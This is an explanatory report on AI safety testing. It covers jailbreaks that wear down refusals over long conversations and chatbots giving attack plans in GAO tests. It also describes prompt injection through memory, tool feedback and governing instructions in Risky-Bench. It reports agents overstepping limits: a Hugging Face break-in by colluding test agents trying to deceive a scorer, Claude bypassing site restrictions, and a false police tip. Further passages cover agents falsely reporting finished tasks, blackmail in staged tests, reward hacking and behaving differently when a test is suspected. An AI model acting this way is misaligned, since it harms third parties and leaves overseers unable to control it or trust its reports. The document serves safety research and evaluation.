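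These percentages do not estimate how often real attacks succeed, because Cisco's team chose many of the prompts for being hard to resist and tested the models without the filters and system instructions of a finished product. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the subject. In its announcement of the study, it concludes that protection has to move outside the model, into measures such as monitoring and filters, and adds that the findings inform its own security product. A replication by a group without a commercial interest would therefore be useful, but Cisco's interest doesn't undermine the comparison between models, since all of them faced the same prompts.

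### Fifty refusals in a row

Conley and Chang's results do not show what happens if the attacker keeps going. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), Salmani and Lewis followed hostile conversations through 51 replies. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for medical guidance that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about building weapons.

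A second copy of the same model played the attacker, so neither side was more capable than the other. The attacker was instructed to keep pursuing the original request. Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

The researchers first explored short conversations exhaustively. At every turn, they generated two versions of the next message, then two continuations of each, and so on, which gave 2,048 complete paths by the sixth reply. They did this ten times for each model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, so for the longer conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request instead. These are the shares of replies that the classifier judged safe:

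| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

All three models refused the weapons request every time at first, so a single-turn test would have given them a perfect score on it. Their refusal rate then fell, with most of the drop by the sixth reply and a slower decline after that.

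The table understates how many conversations included an unsafe reply because it counts only the final reply, the 51st. Most attack tests stop at the first unsafe reply, but Salmani and Lewis let the conversation continue, so one that ended safely may have included several unsafe replies earlier. If 85% of Gemma's final replies to the medical request were unsafe, at least 85% of those conversations included an unsafe reply.

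The classifier's labels show that the attacker's messages generally became safer as the conversations went on, while the replies became less safe. This suggests that the replies did not worsen simply because the attacker became more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis think that a model's earlier concessions stay in its context and make further ones more likely. This is the same process of in-context learning that can draw a chatbot into a user's delusion. They caution that a message can look harmless to the classifier and still pursue the harmful goal, since the conversation has already established what the user wants.

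Two requests and one automated judge are a narrow basis for general claims, and Salmani and Lewis call their results a proof of concept. The models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, all three became less safe on both requests under deliberate pressure, whereas in the studies of long conversations without hostile intent, a longer history made some models safer.

### Tests of released chatbots

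Safeguards can also fail in finished products, which may have filters and monitoring that a bare model lacks. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, two for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

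GAO met some resistance in every case, such as a refusal, the removal of information or an account suspension, and got past it with techniques already in common use. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) adds that one company locked GAO's account only after its chatbot had provided the information, and that another chatbot erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake. Locking an account after the chatbot has answered can stop later requests, but the user already has the information.

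ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios, tested each chatbot once, and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. A single test can show that a chatbot's safeguards can fail, but it provides little evidence of how often they do. If the four chatbots were equally easy to attack, four successful attacks in four tests would be consistent with any success rate above about 40%. The results also cannot show which company has the best safeguards.

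The companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved them since the tests. Raw Story reports that they also raised objections, including that GAO had no control group to show whether someone with a search engine could have found the same material. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid American account, a type the company considers lower-risk and moderates under different rules.

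The objection about a control group is a good one, but it applies only to GAO's claim that the chatbots saved time. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, and argues that the chatbots turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. To establish that saving, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators doing the same job without a chatbot. No control group is needed to see that the safeguards failed. As for SpaceXAI's point, an attacker could exploit a lighter check on paying customers by buying a subscription.

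Some chatbots resist much less. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots by simulating users who were planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the nine other than Claude discouraged violence only about 5% of the time on average.

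### How much harder attacks have become

Measurements of the effort an attack takes are more encouraging than the evidence so far, which could suggest that safeguards have hardly improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looks for *universal jailbreaks*. A jailbreak gets a model to break its developer's rules, and a universal one works across a range of harmful requests. An attacker can reuse it, so it is more dangerous than a trick that gets one answer.

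AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took about 40 times as long, more than seven hours, and required a new method. Both attacks worked about equally well. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and reports that the jailbroken systems' answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

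AISI links the progress to several added layers of protection, including better safety training and trained filters. These filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, learn from examples to recognise dangerous requests or replies. An attacker then has to get the main model to comply without triggering the filter, and wording that works on the model may make the request easier for the filter to detect.

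But a filter protects only against what its developer trained it to catch. AISI notes that some filters cover a single category of misuse and leave others much more exposed, and that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biology. Even within a protected category, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. A strict filter also blocks more legitimate requests in some categories than in others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a strict filter there inconveniences hardly anyone. But many security professionals need help finding flaws in software, and a filter that blocked every such question would make the chatbot useless for that work.

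AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a difficult science test and their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in these scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands things that a weaker filter misses. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

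More recent results are harder to place on a trend. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Six hours is slightly less than the seven AISI needed in the earlier biology test, but it could still be an improvement for cyber safeguards, which were weaker than biological ones to begin with.

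Expert hours are an imperfect measure because they depend on who the expert is and what the expert already knows, and because automation can replace them. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does the searching, money and access limit an attacker, rather than patience or skill.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, which also ran the persuasion tests, gives July estimates of what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheaper to break, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. In Cisco's tests, earlier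 Grok and Gemini models also did much worse than Claude and GPT under sustained attack.

The $14,000 is a minimum for FAR.AI's own attacks, which did not produce a universal jailbreak up to that cost. A better attack could be cheaper, and spending $20,000 might be enough to succeed.

### Costly attacks and impossible attacks

Developers can therefore point to real progress, and critics can point out that experts have got past the safeguards on every system AISI tested. Both are right, because they are applying different standards. One standard is whether a safeguard makes an attack take more skill, time or money, so that fewer people attempt it or carry it through, and the other is whether it makes the attack impossible. There is evidence that safeguards on some systems meet the first standard for some dangers, but no evidence that any safeguard meets the second.

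How much it matters that a safeguard sometimes fails depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a chatbot, and a safeguard stops each of them with 99% probability. About ten will succeed. If they are writing fraudulent emails, the safeguard has prevented about 99% of the damage, and the other ten cases are left to banks and the police. If they are trying to cause an epidemic, ten successes could be catastrophic. To keep the chance of even one success a year below 1%, the safeguard would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. Counting failures in a few hundred or a few thousand test attempts could not establish a rate that low.

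Safeguards that take time and money to bypass work best against harms that need many attackers, each with little to gain. Harassment, petty fraud and impulsive violence are plausible examples. Someone acting in anger may not spend seven hours looking for a way past a refusal, but seven hours would barely delay an organised group that has been planning for a year, and $14,000 is a small expense for a government. For harms where one success is too many, these safeguards have to be one barrier among several, alongside the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work.

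Finding a jailbreak can also take much longer than using one. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, the next thousand people may need only a few minutes each. Getting past the safeguards on AISI's first system took ten minutes because the weakness was already public. How long safeguards stay hard to get past depends on how quickly the developer finds out about a weakness and repairs it. A company can repair a model it hosts, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

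A slow attack also gives the other safeguards time to work. An attack that takes seven hours is likely to produce a series of refused requests, and a company that notices the pattern in the first hour can close the account before the attacker succeeds. But in GAO's tests, one company reacted only after its chatbot had supplied the plan. Testers could report how long an attack takes alongside how long the company takes to detect it. If detection is reliably faster, a safeguard that experts can eventually defeat may still stop most attackers, though a banned attacker can sometimes open another account and resume.

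AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It expects the cost of building a model with a given ability to keep falling, which makes it harder to ensure that every such model is well protected. In its view, strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can still delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. Governments and companies could use the delay to prepare, for example by repairing software flaws before attackers have tools to find them. A safeguard should therefore be judged partly on whether it holds until those defences are in place.

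## Does safe behaviour in chat carry over to agents?

A jailbroken chatbot can supply a plan for an attack, but a person still has to carry it out. An agent can carry out the plan itself, using tools that send emails, run commands and fill in forms. Agents often run on the same models as chatbots, but good safety scores in chat don't necessarily show that an agent is safe.

### What changes when a model acts

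In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip during an automated test at Anthropic. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone nearby who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The same text would have been harmless if a chatbot had written it for a user who asked for a sample entry.

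An agent's mistakes take effect at once, whereas a person can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot. When Claude submitted a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police through a form, nobody checked it first. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. If a detective had believed the tip, monitoring after the event would have come far too late.

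Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. An agent might copy a customer list into a spreadsheet, move it to a shared folder and open the folder to the public. Each step is routine office work, but together they leak the list. All three would probably pass a test that scores one reply at a time.

Refusal is also no longer the only safe response, and sometimes there is nothing to refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude's instructions. These barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Nobody had asked for anything harmful. Claude needed to notice that submitting this form could have serious consequences and choose another task. In other cases, stopping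 halfway through can itself cause harm, and an agent may need to ask its user, undo its last step or hand the job to a person.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model answering questions and an agent built on the same model differ in their inputs, possible outputs, interactions with the world and internal processing. A questionnaire might tell a model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, point out that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A working agent would get the same news in an email about a software update, among unrelated emails, with no mention that it could copy itself.

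The two authors concede that whether these differences change a model's behaviour is an open empirical question. Gringras found that two simple scaffolds hardly changed average scores on question-and-answer tests, so a different set-up doesn't necessarily change behaviour. To find out, researchers have to test the same model both in chat and as an agent.

### Good conduct in chat, misconduct in agent tasks

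MacDiarmid and colleagues published such a comparison in November 2025. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe it as follows:

1. Models went through a realistic form of reinforcement learning and learned to reward hack instead of doing the tasks as intended. They wrote out their reasoning throughout, but the grader saw only the final response.
2. The models then began to misbehave in ways that went well beyond cheating on tasks. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others *emergent misalignment*.
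3. The researchers gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using chat-style prompts.
4. They tested the models in chat-style situations and in agent tasks, including realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

After the safety training, misaligned behaviour fell to zero in the chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in the agent tests. An evaluator who ran only the chat tests would have reported a complete success. The 70% is a share of the original rate, so an agent that had misbehaved in 20% of tasks would still do so in 14%. This was the worst result among several tests.

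The experiment shows that realistic training can produce this kind of gap. Its models had learned to cheat and then received safety training that covered only chat, so the result doesn't establish that any released model has such a gap.

*Inoculation prompting* was the most effective remedy in Dubiński and colleagues' account. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model that it may hack the tests. Cheating then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn that it is the sort of assistant that breaks rules. The method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

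The result depended heavily on how the method was applied. When the researchers inserted the permission into existing records of cheating and trained the model on the edited records, misalignment persisted, especially in agent tests.

### Cues that bring the misconduct back

Dubiński and colleagues ran experiments to find out why a model might pass ordinary tests and still misbehave elsewhere. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could lead it to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński's team tried to suppress this effect, then asked the usual test questions with and without a cue that resembled the bad training data.

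| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, of which 20% were poisoned fish dishes | Boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Question presented as class material | Near zero | 7.1% |
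| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |

A fishing trip has nothing to do with safety, so no tester would think to try it without having seen the training data. The model's misconduct was also much broader than the poisoned recipes in its training.

Agent tasks may work as a cue in the same way, because they are more similar than chats to the tasks in which MacDiarmid's models learned to cheat. That would explain the gap, but these experiments can't confirm it, since Dubiński and colleagues changed only the wording of prompts and did not test agents. The last row of the table is also evidence against a simple version of the explanation. In that experiment, as in MacDiarmid's, bad training came first and corrective training afterwards, yet the correction removed nearly all the misconduct even when the cue was present.

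Inoculation can create new cues that trigger the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, the inoculated models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training instruction, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. They often did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

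MacDiarmid's version may be more durable than this. His models trained on their own outputs and wrote out their reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues found that each of these features reduces misalignment but doesn't eliminate it. In a milder experiment with false trivia answers, training GPT-4.1 on its own outputs instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning helped reduce it from 18.4% to 3.1%.

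### Whom and what an agent trusts

Even a well-meaning agent can be dangerous if it acts on bad information. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 750 everyday tasks in food delivery, shops and travel booking. The researchers had altered each task to tempt the agent into breaking a safety rule. A language model judged whether it did, and two people checked each verdict. Each agent's attack success rate, averaged over all tasks, was between 25% and 60%.

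The results depended on where the attacker could interfere:

- In the user's instructions, an attacker might falsely claim the right to pay from someone else's account. In the delivery tasks, such attacks worked 20.3% of the time on average.
- In the environment, an attacker might hide instructions in a product description. The delivery average was 11.1%.
- In the agent's memory, an attacker might plant a record of an earlier payment from someone else's account, so that another one looks routine. These attacks worked more than half the time on every agent except Claude Haiku 4.5.
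- In tool feedback, a forged reply from the ordering system might tell the agent to place an order without the user's approval. Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 failed over 80% of the time in all three kinds of task.
- In the agent's governing instructions, an attacker might require all payments to go through a "platform subsidy account" that really belongs to a third party. The success rate reached 84% against Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

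The attacks on governing instructions are the least informative about the models, because companies need agents to follow those instructions and someone who can rewrite them already controls the product. Attacks through memory and tool feedback are more worrying because an agent has to rely on both to do anything useful, while a chatbot that answers isolated questions has neither.

Zheng and colleagues then added the relevant safety rules to each agent's instructions and repeated the delivery tasks. The success rate fell to 4.6% for attacks through the user and 4.4% for attacks through the environment, but was still 45.3% for attacks through tool feedback. This setup made reminders more likely to work, because the agents received the exact rules that the attacks were meant to make them break.

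Reasoning, which had made Grok and Gemini safer in earlier tests, often made these agents less safe. All four models that the researchers could test with and without reasoning were more vulnerable to altered governing instructions when reasoning was on, by as much as 42 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents used their reasoning to justify the false instructions instead of questioning them. But for attacks through memory, reasoning lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate by 8 points in every kind of task. Each drop was only four tasks out of 50, but chance is a less likely explanation because the drop was consistent.

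Risky-Bench did not test the models on the same requests in chat, so it can't measure how much safety they lose when they act as agents. But some models that looked safe on AgentHarm, a test that gives agents openly malicious tasks, did badly on Risky-Bench. So an agent may reliably refuse malicious requests and still be misled by a forged receipt.

### Two weeks with email, files and memory

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six agents in a much less controlled setting. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

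A researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that the secret existed. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but when she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and did so again when Ash checked with her. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail, but did not properly verify that the secret was gone.

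Keeping a secret is good behaviour in a chatbot, which normally has only one person to serve. The agent Ash, however, had an owner, and it damaged the owner's property to oblige a stranger. Ash asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, but it asked the wrong person, a mistake that a chat test with a single user can't reveal.

Other agents disclosed private information, obeyed people with no authority over them, passed unsafe practices to one another or reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Agents at this level can do parts of a job alone but can't reliably tell when the job has gone beyond their competence and they should hand it back.

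The study's timeline lists eight harmful cases and four defensive ones, in which agents behaved well. Agents told their owners about suspicious emails, and they very rarely used the features that would have let them work unprompted. Even when told to act independently, they tended to ask for detailed instructions, which made them frustrating to use but also limited the harm they could cause.

Shapira and colleagues set out only to show that certain failures can happen, so their case counts are not failure rates. They gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines and ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent. The study is therefore good evidence about carelessly configured agents, of which there are probably many, but weak evidence about carefully configured ones.

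### The attack on Hugging Face

In all these studies, researchers were looking for failures, but in July 2026 OpenAI ran into one by accident while testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

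OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent retrieves a piece of data called a flag to prove that it has exploited a flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents all installed software through the same internal repository. They discovered they could leave messages there by creating folders. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

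Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained this way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and submitting the flag would have worked. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, after one of them found login credentials exposed on the internet. About 700 agents took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help their peers.

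Testing whether a model refuses to help hackers would have revealed little about this risk, because hacking was the agents' assigned job. They went wrong in choosing whom to hack and why. Their early steps also looked trivial, since creating a folder needed only the permission to install software. A chat test involves one model and one user, so it can't detect agents recruiting each other.

The incident can't show how large the gap between chat and agent behaviour is. METR did not compare the agents with the same models in chat, and the main model involved was an internal one that the investigators could not query. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The 700 attackers can't be counted as 700 independent failures, because the agents read the same messages and took assignments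 from one another, so a bad idea could spread from one agent to the rest.

### Claude on real websites

The false police tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

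These cases are more ordinary than the Hugging Face attack, which makes them more relevant to everyday agents. Some came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude, so the problem also occurs outside hacking tests. In most cases, Claude was pursuing a legitimate goal, met an obstacle and worked around it. But a collection of examples can't show how often agents do this, or whether the same model would have approved of the workaround if someone had described it in a chat.

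Two other investigations by Anthropic give some idea of how often such behaviour occurs, though their results differ greatly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others of similar severity. In all four, Claude was being tested and had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic criticised Claude for disregarding evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing its task recklessly.

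By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (95% interval about 11% to 35%). AISI had given the model a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately enabled and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Most of the 481 million transcripts involved far less opportunity to do damage, and only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look. An agent's record is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many such opportunities it had.

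### Permissions and training on agent tasks

Agents could plausibly end up safer than chatbots, because software can inspect an agent's action before it happens, while nobody can take back dangerous instructions once a user has read them. An owner can let an agent read a calendar but not change it, or require approval for every payment. In Shen and colleagues' inbox tests, a program that checked each action against the user's rules stopped GPT-5.5 from breaking any of them.

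*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar check in Anthropic's own tests, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, though none led to a breach of outside systems. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings.

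Permissions work only if their designers anticipate what an agent can do with them. OpenAI's agents used their permission to install software to create a message board. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email but had enough access to reset the account, so the missing tool made the outcome worse. Tighter permissions also make an agent less useful; for example, an agent that can't spend money can't book a trip. A user who has to approve every click may stop reading the requests.

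The other hope is to train models on agent tasks as well as on chat. Agents' results in staged dilemmas are encouraging. Earlier research had found that leading models would commit blackmail and corporate espionage in such scenarios. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company considers the behaviour fully removed from newer models. Working as an agent also doesn't always make a model less safe. Sun and colleagues found that their agents handled harmful requests better after a few ordinary tasks.

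But the same research programme has since recorded agents altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf. A model can stop blackmailing people in a well-known test without having learned to be honest with its users. Developers can add each new failure to the next round of training, which should make agents safer in similar situations. Permissions have to prevent harm in other situations, but in the Hugging Face attack they failed at the same time as the agents' judgement.

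## What does a test show when the model recognises it as a test?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and they broke in mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Other models guess this without being told. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will make it look safer than it is, and sending more prompts won't correct the error. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes two forms of this behaviour. A model can hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, which is known as *sandbagging*, or it can present itself as more cooperative than it is.

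### Mentioning a test, believing in it and acting on it

Researchers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes wrote "This looks like a test of alignment". But a model may mention the possibility only to dismiss it, or suspect a test without writing so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never mentioned a test in staged dilemmas for agents. That result alone doesn't show whether the models failed to notice the test or noticed and didn't mention it. To look for unstated suspicion, researchers use *probes*, small programs trained to detect a property in a model's internal activity.

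A model's belief that it is being tested does not determine how it will behave. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked o3 during a part of OpenAI's training meant only to make it more capable. The share of alignment test runs in which o3 said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. Yet in many of those tests it misbehaved as often as before, or more often. A model can recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction.

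The two researchers use the word *metagaming* for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Between the end of that training and o3's release, metagaming and misconduct changed together, but in opposite directions in different tests:

- In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%.
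- In a test where the model learns that a high score will have consequences it may not want, such as blocking its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

The log result is encouraging if o3 learned to behave well for good reasons. But o3 may instead have learned not to write about the test, much as the model in Google's accidental experiment learned to hack without mentioning it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which had happened.

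### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a model never causes harm in cases it classifies as likely tests, and causes harm in 2% of all other cases. If it classifies 96% of test cases as likely tests, harm can occur only in the remaining 4%, and the tester measures a harm rate of 4% × 2% = 0.08%. If it classifies only 10% of cases in real use as likely tests, the real rate is 90% × 2% = 1.8%, more than twenty times higher.

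In general, if s is the share of cases in which the model is suspicious, and h₀ and h₁ are its harm rates when unsuspecting and suspicious, then

harm rate = (1 − s)h₀ + s·h₁

The error depends heavily on h₁. Here are the results for other values of it, with everything else in the example unchanged:

| Harm rate when suspicious | Rate measured in the test | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08% | 1.8% |
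| 1% | 1.04% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 4.88% | 2.3% |

If suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, the test is accurate even if the model nearly always suspects it is being tested. If the model behaves worse when it is suspicious, perhaps because it thinks nobody real can get hurt, the test exaggerates the danger. There is also no error if the model is as suspicious in real use as in the test. We therefore can't work out how misleading a test is from a suspicion rate such as 96% unless we also know how often the model is suspicious in use and how suspicion changes its behaviour.

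Suspicion also reduces the amount of useful evidence. If a model gave no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts, we could normally conclude with 95% confidence that its harm rate was below about 0.6%. But if it suspected a test in 96% of them, only about 21 prompts would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper bound on its harm rate in that condition would be about 13%.

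### How often models suspect a test

The 96% in the example comes from a real test, reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It is the share of cases in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't mean the model was convinced in all of those cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

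In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published a day after AISI's account, treats test recognition as part of the problem of external validity. The company supplements its fixed set of tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which someone tries to provoke misconduct.

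Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that, in samples of real use from early 2026, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. Both are minimum estimates, because reviewers saw only text that an automated system had flagged. They also come from different models than the test figures. Even so, the gap between hundredths of a per cent in use and tens of per cent in tests is too large to dismiss.

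Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their American rivals. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

### Experiments that change the suspicion

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) examines how test awareness affects behaviour by comparing replies that show it with replies that don't, in three open-weight models. QwQ-32B carried out the requested action in 16.4% of the cases where its reasoning showed awareness of a test and 38.8% of the others. The figures were 14.5% and 46.1% for Qwen3-32B, and 30.4% and 43.4% for Distill-Qwen-32B.

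We can't attribute those gaps to awareness, because the cases themselves differed. For example, more of the cases in which the model recognised the test were openly hypothetical. To look for a causal effect, Abdelnabi and Salem trained probes that identified awareness with 93% to 95% accuracy, then used the probes to push the models' internal activity towards or away from awareness, a technique called *steering*. They expected that awareness might change behaviour in either direction, because a model that suspects a test may try to pass it or may comply more readily when no real consequences seem possible.

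Some steering experiments on leading models support the first possibility. In one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering cut the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI safety. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

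A serious objection to attributing these results to suspicion is that the pattern of activity a researcher suppresses may also take part in refusing harmful requests. Suppressing it could then make the model more compliant even if its beliefs about the test made no difference. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises this objection and gives some evidence for it. The neurons it identifies carry information about both awareness of being tested and refusal. Suppressing them reduced mentions of a test, while suppressing random neurons had little effect.

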